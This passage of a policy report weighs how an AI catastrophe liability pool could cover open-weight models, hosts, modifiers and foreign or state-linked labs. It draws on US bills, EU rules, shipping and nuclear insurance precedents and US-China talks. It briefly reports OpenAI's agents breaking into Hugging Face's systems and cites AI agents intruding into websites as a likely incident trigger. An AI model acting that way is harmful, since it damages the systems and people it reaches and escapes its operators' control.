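The institute's product liability bill counts a commercial host as a distributor. Hosts and deployers could share liability for a defective model if they were a proximate cause of the harm. A modifier could replace the original developer as the liable manufacturer, but only if its changes caused the harm and the developer could not reasonably have foreseen them or known that its release would enable them. The bill would also cover new harm from models that developers published before it took effect, when they could not have insured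 against that harm.

The ARCH Act would need one more change to work with a pool. Its ban on contracts that make others indemnify a frontier developer is meant to protect smaller businesses. But liability insurance is also a contract to indemnify, and neither an insurance company nor a mutual insurer is a frontier developer, so the ban, read literally, would make the pool's policies unenforceable.

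### The European rules

The EU AI Act's definitions could help determine who should join a pool, although the Act regulates developers' conduct and does not compensate victims. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models treat a developer that uploads a model to someone else's site as the provider, the party responsible for the model under the Act. Hosting the model does not make the site its provider.

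Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Kimi K2.5, a third would be about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it would be 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so someone who removes them would not become a provider under this test.

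If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk. For our 10^26 example, that is a tenth of the threshold that would apply if the compute were known. So a modifier could fall under the rule because the original developer published too little information.

The Commission admits that few modifications may reach the threshold now, but expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute. A pool that copied the rule would gain few members and little protection against small but dangerous changes. Anyone who modified a systemic-risk model and crossed the threshold would take on the duties for that class of model. This suits a pool better, because someone who can afford that much compute is likely to be a company that can pay something.

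The Act exempts open-source developers from preparing certain technical documents and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. It also notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

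To qualify, a developer that publishes its weights must also license the model so that people can use, change and share it freely, and it can't charge for the model. A ban on commercial use would disqualify it, as would requiring companies with many users to get an extra licence. Epoch classes Google's Gemma 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as open models with restrictions on use, so whether they qualify would depend on those restrictions.

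Compensation comes under a separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products. A May 2026 correction clarified that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects hobbyists and many academics, but probably not the companies behind the strongest open models. Giving a product away can still be a commercial activity, and Z.ai and DeepSeek both sell access to models whose weights they publish. IAPP (2024), a professional association for privacy specialists, adds that supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial.

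Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. The original developer could also argue that its model was safe until someone removed the safeguards. Victims would answer that a model with safeguards so easy to remove was defective from the start. Courts have not yet settled the question.

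The directive covers less than a catastrophe pool would need to. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury and damage to personal property, but not for damage to property used only for professional purposes, so a power company could not use it to recover the cost of a wrecked substation. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a scheme "preferably not funded by public revenue". A pool funded by a levy on AI developers would fit that description, though the directive doesn't require any country to create one.

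| Party | ARCH Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act | EU AI Act guidelines | EU product liability directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Liable if a frontier developer | Liable if a frontier developer, unless an unforeseeable change caused the harm | Provider | Liable, unless the model is open-source and non-commercial |
| Modifier | Liable only if also a frontier developer | Liable for harm from an unforeseeable change | Provider if it used over a third of the original compute | Liable after a substantial change outside the developer's control |
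| Host | Exempt if independent | May share liability | Not the provider | Possibly liable if it cannot identify a responsible supplier |
| Deployer | Exempt if independent | May share liability | Not the model's provider | Liable if it makes a defective product that includes the model |

### A premium for a free model

The pool could charge the developer a premium to cover the harm that its published model might do. Ignoring the insurer's costs, the calculation is:

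*yearly premium = chance of a covered loss in a year × size of the loss*

If a newly published model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion covered loss, the premium is $10 million a year, or $50 million for the five years in the ARCH Act. Ten years of cover would cost $100 million. The premium is proportional to the chance of a loss, which nobody has enough data to estimate precisely. At 0.01% a year, five years of cover would cost $5 million, and at 1% it would cost $500 million.

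Trout estimated commercial rates of 6% to 10% of the limit for policies much smaller than $10 billion. At those rates, $10 billion of cover would cost $600 million to $1 billion a year, if anyone would sell it. A pool could charge closer to the expected loss because retrospective assessments would supply most of the money.

The risk would probably change over the five years. Better defences may make an old model less useful to an attacker, and newer open models may replace it, but people may also find ways to make the old model more capable. The pool could collect the full $50 million at the start and refund part of it if the risk fell. It should not rely on yearly payments, because if a developer stopped paying in the third year, the pool would still bear the risk from released weights that nobody could recall.

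A large company could pay $50 million from its other businesses. For a start-up with $20 million in yearly revenue, that would be two and a half years of sales, and a university laboratory might have no income from the model at all. Some of these developers would keep their weights private. That is acceptable if the pool's estimate of the danger is roughly right, since strangers would otherwise bear the $50 million cost, but bad if the pool has overestimated the danger of a useful model.

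People who modify or use an open-weight model would be poor sources of a $50 million contribution to the pool. If 1,000 people published modified versions, each would owe $50,000, and many would publish anonymously to avoid paying. If users paid instead, 5 million downloads would mean a charge of $10 each. But that charge would not reflect use, since one copy can serve a million people while another sits unused. The first user to pay could also give copies to everyone else.

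A charge on deployers could at least rise with use. If companies that run the model for customers process 100 trillion tokens a year, a $10 million annual premium would add 10 cents per million tokens. In AISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 cost about 46 cents per million tokens and DeepSeek V4-Pro just over 1 cent. The charge would raise GLM-5.2's price by about 22% and multiply DeepSeek V4-Pro's by more than nine. Customers of the cheaper model would have a strong reason to run it themselves or find a deployer outside the scheme. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less, so many customers could do so at home.

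### Hosting sites as collectors

Hosts could help the pool collect premiums without paying for disasters themselves. A law could forbid a host from accepting a large new model until the uploader showed a certificate from the pool. The certificate would confirm that the developer was a member and had paid its premium, or that the model was exempt. The host would only need to check a reference number. The pool would receive the premium before the model was published, while it could still withhold the certificate.

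Collecting from downloaders would be much harder. Hosts would have to bill people around the world for files that are currently free, and copies would spread through file-sharing networks. Developers could also avoid a check at upload by putting the weights on their own servers or on a foreign site. Many established companies would still comply to stay on the main sites, where customers can easily find their models, but the check would have little effect on developers determined to avoid the pool.

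Modified versions would need a separate rule. If a hobbyist made small changes to a certified model and uploaded the result, the original certificate could cover it. If a modifier had used a third as much compute as it took to train the original, the host could ask for a new certificate, though it would have to rely on the modifier to report the amount accurately. The pool could also test popular versions and tell hosts to remove the dangerous ones, which would slow their spread but could not recall existing copies.

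Under the ARCH Act, an independent host would be exempt from strict liability whether or not it checked certificates, so lawmakers would need to add a separate penalty for failing to check. Full joint liability would give hosts a stronger incentive to check, but a small site might then refuse every advanced model. A fixed fine for accepting an uncertified model, with protection for hosts that did check, would be easier for large and small sites to bear.

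### Whether to exempt open releases

Defenders of open models have good reasons to want an exemption. Researchers can study an open model's internals, and AISI's Model Transparency team does some work that requires access to weights. Users can run the model privately and adapt it to their needs, and its developer can't later change or withdraw it. A pool that made publication too expensive would reduce all these benefits.

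The research argument supports lower charges for models that pose little danger. It is weaker for the most dangerous models, because trusted researchers could work on those under a confidentiality agreement before anyone else received the weights. An exemption for universities would not solve the problem either. The AI Alliance, an industry and academic coalition that promotes open AI, objected that a similar exemption in New York's RAISE Act ignored the dangers that academic models might pose. It also complained that the law would be unworkable for the open-source developers it covered. A developer that cannot supervise its users has a good objection to duties that continue for years after release, but a single payment before release would largely avoid that problem.

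Open models also compete with closed ones on price. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open GLM-5.2. In another pair, it paid $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. Exempting open developers from the pool would help keep these cheaper models available, but part of their price advantage would come from leaving victims to bear the risk while closed developers paid premiums. Governments that want to protect this competition could openly pay part of the premium instead. Taxpayers would then know the cost, and developers with safer models would still pay lower premiums.

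Another benefit of releasing weights is that outsiders may find faults that the developer missed. When they find a fault in ordinary open-source software, users can install a corrected version, but an attacker who wants a dangerous model will keep the old one. Independent scrutiny is therefore most useful before release, when a pool could pay experts to examine the model.

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders: a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang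 can. Hugging Face's experience shows that the defensive benefit is real, but one case isn't enough for a pool to work out how much to reduce the premium.

A complete exemption would also create a bad incentive. In the earlier example, Lab E would owe $5 billion for Lab C's disaster. If open developers were exempt, E could try to escape future assessments by releasing its models' weights. It would save the most by doing this when it was least able to pay for any harm those models caused. A narrower exemption would avoid this problem. As with the lower tier for small developers, the pool could waive the premium for a model that passed independent tests for dangerous abilities, but these tests would be run with the model's safeguards removed. The developer would keep its other obligations to the pool, including paying its share of the cost of disasters that other members caused.

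## Foreign and state-linked labs

Some of the companies that develop the strongest open models keep their staff, computers and money mostly in China, so an American pool might have nothing to seize after a disaster. To make such a company pay, a country must apply its law to the company, win a judgment against it and collect the money. The United States can often apply its law to a foreign developer and sometimes win a judgment, but collecting the money is much harder.

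### Applying the law

Congress can regulate conduct abroad that affects the United States, but courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. A pool statute would therefore have to cover foreign developers expressly and define the connection that brings a developer under it. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, for example, would apply if residents of the state suffered the harm or if people could use the model there.

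Harm is a good basis for holding a developer liable, but a poor one for making it join a pool. Suppose a Chinese developer, Lab G, has no American customers. If G's model shuts down an American power grid, the United States has an obvious reason to claim damages from G. But if Lab C causes the disaster, G has hurt nobody and sold nothing in the country, so an American demand that it help pay C's residual loss would look arbitrary. Membership should depend on a connection that exists before the disaster, and the most obvious one is offering a model to American customers.

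### Getting a judgment

A court must have personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the particular defendant. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer whose Hailuo service makes images and videos, for copyright infringement. The defendants, based in Shanghai and Singapore, argued that American courts lacked personal jurisdiction over them. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the court considered their contacts with the United States as a whole and found that an application to register the MINIMAX trademark there was enough for jurisdiction at that stage of the case.

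That helps against a company building an American business, but it would help less against a lab that publishes weights on a foreign website and has registered nothing in the United States. The studios also sued under federal copyright law, which let the court count contacts across the whole country. Victims who sued under a state liability law would usually have to show that the lab had a sufficient connection with that state.

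Congress could make jurisdiction easier to establish. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (Roberts, 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that treats the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority as having consented to certain American lawsuits if they engage in specified conduct. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of the holding, the Court upheld the statute because it tied jurisdiction to conduct that involved the United States and raised sensitive questions of foreign policy. A federal pool statute could similarly treat a developer as consenting to suit when it offers a frontier model to Americans.

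It is uncertain how much jurisdiction Congress can give federal courts over foreign labs. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules On Fifth Amendment Due Process Analysis* (2025) explains that the Constitution restricts federal courts' jurisdiction less than state courts', but that the Supreme Court declined to set the outer limits. The federal appeals court in Washington has since upheld the dismissal of racketeering claims against three companies in a dispute between foreign parties about events abroad, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*. A claim that Lab G owed money for C's disaster would at least concern harm in the United States, but G's link to that harm would be weak.

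Even a court willing to hear the case has to wait until the defendant is served. The studios sued MiniMax in September 2025, and three months later the judge threatened to dismiss the case because they had not yet served the company. *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* (Levy, 2025) reports that specialists had told the studios that service in China and Singapore could take 8 to 24 months. Gathering evidence could take longer, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. In a case about a catastrophe, that data might include training records and the logs of the attack.

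A foreign state can also claim immunity from suit in American courts under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, unless an exception applies. The same protection covers a separate company if it is an organ of a foreign state or if the state directly owns most of its shares.

The exception most useful to a pool covers commercial activity. Courts look at the nature of the activity and ignore its purpose, so selling access to a chatbot is commercial even if a ministry does it for political reasons. The lawsuit must be based on one of the following:

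- commercial activity in the United States;
- an act in the United States connected with commercial activity elsewhere;
- an act abroad, connected with commercial activity abroad, that has a direct effect in the United States.

A state-owned lab that sold a faulty model to American hospitals could therefore lose its immunity. An intelligence agency that used the same model to attack those hospitals would probably keep it, because sabotage is not a commercial activity. A separate exception covers injuries in the United States, but courts have read it narrowly. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware. The appeals court dismissed his claim because part of the wrongdoing took place abroad. A government that attacked from its own territory could rely on the same reasoning, unless the victims were able to use one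 of the exceptions for terrorism.

### Collecting the money

In March 2025, a federal judge ordered the Chinese government and several other Chinese defendants to pay Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the coronavirus pandemic. An appeals court had allowed that claim under the commercial-activity exception to sovereign immunity and rejected the rest of Missouri's case. China refused to take part, so the judge ruled by default. Missouri then had to look for Chinese property it could legally seize. American law protects embassies and most central bank reserves, and usually treats a state-owned company's property as separate from the government's.

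A private lab has no such immunity, but it may have few assets in the United States. If Lab G sold subscriptions to Americans, a U.S. court might seize its bank accounts or the payments its customers still owed. To collect anything more, the pool would have to go to a Chinese court.

The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts can enforce an American judgment on the basis of reciprocity, and a court in Wuhan first did so in 2017. It ordered payment of roughly $150,000 awarded in Los Angeles, noting that a federal court in California had earlier enforced a Chinese judgment against an American helicopter maker. Other Chinese courts have since done the same. They can still refuse if the defendant did not receive proper notice, or if enforcement would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. They can also decline to enforce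 the part of an award that greatly exceeds the actual loss.

A pool's bill would also be open to the objection that it is much like a foreign tax, which courts generally don't collect. Someone injured by G would have an ordinary claim for damages, but G's share of C's residual loss would be a payment imposed by an American statute. Chinese rules adopted in 2021 also let the government forbid companies to comply with foreign laws that it considers unjustifiably extraterritorial. A bill for several billion dollars from an American pool would be an obvious case for using them.

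### What a ban can do

Governments can exclude a foreign developer's products without winning a lawsuit. In July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, though the order did not become public until October. It also covers DeepSeek's affiliates and products that other companies built with DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). The department argued that DeepSeek stores data in China, where the government has extensive access to private companies' infrastructure, and that the models might contain malware or other security flaws.

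Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek under the order, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order also excludes national security systems and purchases by the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, which have their own rules, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The order is therefore much narrower than a national ban, although it could lead to one. The United States told federal agencies to remove the Russian company Kaspersky's software in 2017 and later banned the company from selling antivirus and cybersecurity products to anyone in the country, according to *BOD 17-01*, a page from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

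A ban reduces the number of Americans exposed to a product, but it raises no money for victims and removes the developer's main reason to join a pool. Government purchasing could be a more useful incentive. If federal agencies bought only models whose developers belonged to the pool, a foreign lab would have something to gain by joining. The rule would also cover American products built on that lab's models.

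Diplomacy may limit how strictly a government enforces such a rule. In 2025, a US interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, which restricts listed companies' access to American goods and technology. According to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), the administration then held the listings back to avoid antagonising Beijing. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reported that when the DeepSeek order became public, China's commerce ministry called such measures "discriminatory" and demanded that Washington revoke them.

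### Money before market access

A market-access condition applies to anyone who offers a product in a country, wherever the company is based. A country with a pool could require every developer of a frontier model to name a local agent, accept the jurisdiction of its courts and post security before its first sale there. Victims could then serve a lawsuit on the agent rather than wait a long time to serve it in China, and the pool could collect from the security without going through a Chinese court.

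The EU AI Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before it puts a general-purpose model on the market, unless the Act's open-source exemption applies. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required technical documents, keeps a copy for ten years and deals with the European Commission's AI Office. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the office why. The Commission can fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model. The Act doesn't require the representative to hold money to compensate victims.

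The EU's product liability directive gives victims a local defendant. If the manufacturer of a defective product is outside the EU, victims can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, they can sue a company that stores and ships the product. Failing that, a distributor becomes liable if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to an online marketplace if an ordinary consumer would think that the marketplace, or a seller under its control, was supplying the product.

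The Product Liability Directive's chain of liable parties suits physical goods better than downloaded models. A person who downloads weights directly from a Chinese website may have no importer, warehouse or distributor to sue. A European company that puts the model into its own product is easier to find, but might have only a few employees and no insurance. The developer's representative under the AI Act might also count as the manufacturer's representative under the directive, depending on the terms of its mandate. If so, few firms would take the job without a large guarantee from the developer.

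Under the Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed in 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, most ships over 300 gross tons need a certificate of financial responsibility to use American waters. To get one, the operator must name an American agent to receive lawsuits and show that it can pay up to its liability limit. It can use insurance, a surety bond or another company's guarantee. It can also rely on its own wealth if it keeps enough of it in the United States. Victims can sue the guarantor directly. The Coast Guard can turn away or detain a ship without a certificate, and the government can seize it.

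Just before this system began in 1994, the main ship insurers refused to provide the guarantees because they did not want victims to sue them directly. Shipowners warned that oil deliveries to the United States might stop, but specialist firms provided the guarantees instead and deliveries continued. AI developers may similarly threaten to leave a market, and governments should not believe every such threat. However, the law limits liability for an oil spill, and nobody has yet shown that a guarantor would accept a comparable AI risk worth billions.

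Suppose an AI pool has such a rule, and Lab G starts selling in the United States and joins with a weight of 20. The other paying members have a combined weight of 80, so G owes a fifth of C's $40 billion residual loss, or $8 billion. The statute requires each member to have a quarter of its likely share within the pool's reach. G has no American assets, so it provides a $2 billion letter of credit. If a Chinese court refuses to enforce the remaining $6 billion, the pool still gets $2 billion, and the other members divide $38 billion. Lab A then pays $14.25 billion, compared with $15 billion without G and $12 billion if G had paid in full.

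At a fee of 2%, the letter of credit costs G $40 million a year. With a 0.5% yearly chance of such a disaster, G would also pay an average of $10 million a year if the pool can collect only the security, or $40 million if it can collect everything. G would probably stay if it made $400 million a year from American customers and leave if it made $30 million. A higher security requirement would bring in more money from the labs that stayed but drive more labs away.

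Whether a developer needs a letter of credit should depend on how much the pool could seize from it, not on its nationality. Meta owns American data centres worth far more than $2 billion, so it would not need one. An American start-up with few assets would, just as G does. China could still object that the rule mostly affects foreign companies, but the United States could answer that objection better than if the law named China.

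### Downloads, attacks and labs that stay away

A condition on sales does not affect a file that someone downloads from a foreign server. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor's view that you "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen your own defences instead. A regulator could still treat an American cloud company that offers Lab G's open model as the importer, and require the company to provide G's security. But this would not affect a criminal with a private copy.

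An attacker can also run the model outside the United States. If a group in a third country used G's weights to disable American hospitals, neither the group nor G would have entered the American market. The victims might have a good legal claim against both and still be unable to collect from either. The pool could pay them only if its statute covered disasters caused by parties outside the pool.

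The third gap is labs that do not want American customers. A military laboratory has no reason to post security for the right to sell chatbots in California, and a private lab may decide it can earn enough at home. Excluding them from the American market would not put pressure on either. Both may still want American chips or the outputs of American models, so the United States could make pool membership a condition of an export licence or of access to a leading model.

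Recent accusations against Chinese developers suggest that some labs would evade such conditions. A State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times. In September 2026, American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models "at an industrial scale" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The agencies said that the companies had sent their requests through several routes to avoid restrictions. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusations. If the accusations are true, a lab could get much of what it wanted from the United States without joining the pool.

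### Ships inside and outside the insurance clubs

Shipping offers the best evidence on whether market access can bring foreign companies into a pool. Shipowners insure their liability to others through mutuals called protection and indemnity clubs. The twelve clubs in the International Group cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to the Group's 2024 figures cited in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026), which proposes similar mutuals for businesses that sell or use AI agents. The clubs share claims above $10 million and jointly buy reinsurance that extends cover to $3.1 billion. Further calls on the clubs bring the total to about $9 billion.

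Countries, banks and customers press shipowners to carry insurance, although no world government makes them join a liability pool. Under an international convention on oil pollution, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo needs a certificate of insurance. Countries in the convention must demand the certificate from such tankers using their ports, even if the ship's own country has not joined. Another convention covers pollution from the fuel of larger ships of every kind. The EU requires insurance for ships of 300 gross tons or more that enter its ports. Banks also ask for good insurance before they lend against a ship, as do many companies before they hire one.

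These rules require insurance, but shipowners can buy it outside the clubs. The International Group became dominant because it could offer more cover than its competitors and because ports and banks trusted its certificates. It can also refuse bad risks. Afroze points out that clubs can raise charges or withdraw cover if a member neglects safety, which would make it harder for the member's ship to trade.

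The system began to lose tankers when sanctions gave some owners a reason to avoid Western services. From December 2022, the G7 countries and the EU barred their companies from insuring shipments of Russian crude oil sold above a price cap. Many old tankers joined the "shadow fleet", a group of ships with obscure owners and often doubtful insurance that carry Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil. The EU listed the first 27 ships linked to the Russian trade in June 2024, and its list reached 342 in May 2025 and almost 600 by that December. The list's growth partly reflects more active enforcement, so the fleet itself may have grown more slowly. Estimates of the fleet's size in late 2025 ranged from about 900 to more than 1,400 tankers, depending on the definition.

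These numbers are compatible with the clubs' share of more than 90%. Oil tankers make up a little over a quarter of the world fleet by carrying capacity, so if a sixth of them left, the clubs would lose less than 5% of world shipping. Their share would still look impressive, even though they had lost some of the ships most likely to cause an expensive spill. An AI pool's members could likewise own 95% of the world's AI computing power while the most dangerous lab was outside the pool.

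Some countries accept other insurers. India, a large buyer of Russian oil, has approved several Russian insurers to cover ships that visit its ports, so a shipowner who loses access to Europe can keep trading. Chinese labs have an even larger alternative market at home, and China could create its own certificate for them.

Coastal countries also have limited power over a ship that is only passing by. On Christmas Day 2024, the tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland and damaged a power cable and several data cables. Finnish authorities boarded the ship and brought three of its officers to trial. In October 2025, a Helsinki court dismissed the case, including the cable owners' claims for damages, ruling that it had no jurisdiction because the damage had occurred outside Finland's territorial waters. Prosecutors said they would appeal. Finland had at least held the ship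 and its officers, while the victims of an AI attack from abroad would probably have no hold over the equipment or people responsible.

International funds can pay for some oil spills when a ship has no valid insurance, so a missing member does not always leave victims with nothing. The comparison's greater weakness is that an open model can reach a million users without passing any official, while a tanker must eventually bring its oil to a port, where an official can ask for a certificate. The shipping precedent therefore supports market-access conditions for labs that sell a service, but is little help with weights that anyone can download.

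### Owned, funded, directed or hired by a government

State-linked labs have very different legal positions. A majority state-owned lab can claim immunity under American law, but may lose it when it does business. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi government and publishes the Falcon open models, is a likely example. A pool could require it to post security and waive immunity before selling a hosted model to Americans. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act recognises such waivers, and lenders often demand them from governments.

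State funding alone has less legal effect. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has raised money from investment funds owned by several Chinese cities, but a minority state stake does not give a company immunity. The stake may affect the company's ability to pay, since a city might rescue a prominent local company after a disaster, but a foreign pool could not count on a rescue.

State direction is harder to prove. The Department of Homeland Security describes DeepSeek as privately owned, while the State Department official quoted by Reuters said the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations. The security agencies alleged that the six companies probably distilled American models with the Chinese government's knowledge. Even if true, these claims would not make DeepSeek a state-owned company. A federal appeals court rejected a similar immunity claim by NSO Group, a private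 Israeli spyware maker that said it had acted for foreign governments when it attacked WhatsApp users. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, later won damages. A state-directed lab might therefore lose in court, but its government could still block collection of damages in its own country.

The fourth kind of link arises when a developer's own government is its customer or operates its model. Suppose Lab A gives the US military a private copy of a model, and military staff use it in a way that causes a disaster. The United States has its own immunity, which the Federal Tort Claims Act waives only in part, and courts sometimes protect contractors that followed government specifications, so victims might be unable to sue either the government or A. A pool statute should specify whether the pool covers such losses. If it does, A's competitors would pay for military decisions they could not influence.

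Nuclear law separates government work from commercial power. When a contractor runs a nuclear site for the Department of Energy, the department promises to cover the contractor's liability, and commercial reactor operators do not share the cost. An AI statute could similarly make the government responsible for models it operates, while the pool still covers ordinary sales to government offices.

A government can also make its own companies join. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the US government, runs seven large reactors and takes part in the Price-Anderson pool on the same terms as private operators. At about $158 million per reactor, it could owe around $1.1 billion after an accident at another operator's reactor, before a possible 5% surcharge. The yearly limit would cap its instalments at about $173 million.

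The TVA needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as other operators do, so the regulator has power over it despite its state ownership. Congress also allowed people to sue it. In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the TVA could face the same liability as a private company when it acted commercially, in that case by repairing a power line. A publicly owned body can therefore belong to a pool when its owner agrees, but the TVA example offers no way to compel a lab that belongs to another government.

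### A pool of states

A treaty could solve the collection problem by making governments owe the money. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, adopted in 1997 and in force since 2015, does this for nuclear accidents. The country where the accident happens must first make available at least 300 million Special Drawing Rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, or about $420 million. If the damage is greater, all the member countries contribute to an additional fund.

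Most of a country's contribution depends on its reactors:

*capacity contribution = thermal capacity in megawatts × 300 Special Drawing Rights*

The United States has about 290,000 megawatts of thermal capacity, so this part comes to 87 million Special Drawing Rights, or about $120 million. The countries add 10% to the total and divide that addition according to their shares of the United Nations budget. A cap limits what a country pays for an accident elsewhere. Half of the fund is available to all victims, and the other half is for victims outside the country where the accident happened.

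Under the convention, normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims, and the other members must recognise their judgments. This avoids competing lawsuits, but foreign victims have to trust those courts. The statute's drafters could not simply copy this rule for AI, because a developer in one country might train a model that someone in a second country uses to cause damage in a third, and each country would have some claim to be where the accident happened.

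By 2025, eleven countries had joined: Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. China, Russia, France and South Korea had not, though all four have many reactors. Some countries rely on other nuclear liability treaties instead. The additional fund is therefore small, probably a few hundred million dollars, and would cover little of a $40 billion loss.

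The United States can recover some of its contribution from industry. Under a 2007 law, American nuclear suppliers must reimburse the government through a retrospective assessment after an accident abroad that Price-Anderson does not cover. Under a similar AI treaty, Washington could pay the international fund and then bill its own labs, and Beijing could do the same with Chinese labs. Neither government would need to collect from a company in the other's territory.

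The formula would be hard to negotiate. If contributions were proportional to AI computing power, and American companies had 75% of the members' total against China's 15%, the United States would owe $7.5 billion towards a $10 billion fund after a disaster caused by a Chinese lab. China would owe $1.5 billion if an American lab caused it. A cap on payments for foreign disasters would reduce the American share but also shrink the fund. China might also object because any measure of computing power would require it to disclose its data centres or allow inspections of them.

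### What the US-China talks could add

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI incidents, which a treaty would have to address before compensation. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry similarly described a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

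By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as established. He said it would let either country quickly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. Neither government has announced any discussion of paying for damage.

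The channel could still provide some things that a pool lacks. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

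If the governments agreed on such a threshold, a later compensation agreement could use it to decide which incidents count. Prompt notices would also help establish whose model was involved while the evidence still existed. Shared testing methods might eventually let an American pool accept a Chinese laboratory's safety results when setting a Chinese developer's charges, but that would require far more trust than sending a warning. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

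Rival states have settled claims of this kind before, for much smaller sums. In 1978, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Both countries had joined a 1972 treaty that makes a state liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, including objects launched by private companies. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and protesters damaged American diplomatic buildings in China. That year, the United States agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the American buildings.

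An agreement making each government liable for its own labs, up to a modest limit, would follow these precedents more closely than an American pool with Chinese members. It could also cover military and state-directed labs that no market-access condition can bind, provided the two governments could agree on whose system caused the damage. Governments often deny responsibility for cyberattacks, so it would be easier to start with accidents.

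## Whether the riskiest developers would stay outside, and who would pay for them

The developers that are hardest to bind may also be the ones most likely to cause a disaster. If so, a pool would collect money from careful companies and leave the careless ones alone. The objection runs in three steps:

1. The most dangerous developers would be outsiders.
2. Membership would not make them any safer.
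3. The pool would therefore miss most of the risk.

### What makes a developer dangerous

"Dangerous" can refer to a developer's capability (what its best models can do), its care (how well it tests, guards and monitors them) or its exposure (how many people can use them without supervision). One lab might build the world's most capable model and let few people use it, while another publishes a weaker model for anyone to use.

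A rough formula shows how the three combine when criminals misuse a model:

*expected successful attacks = attempts × share that safeguards fail to stop × chance that an unblocked attempt succeeds*

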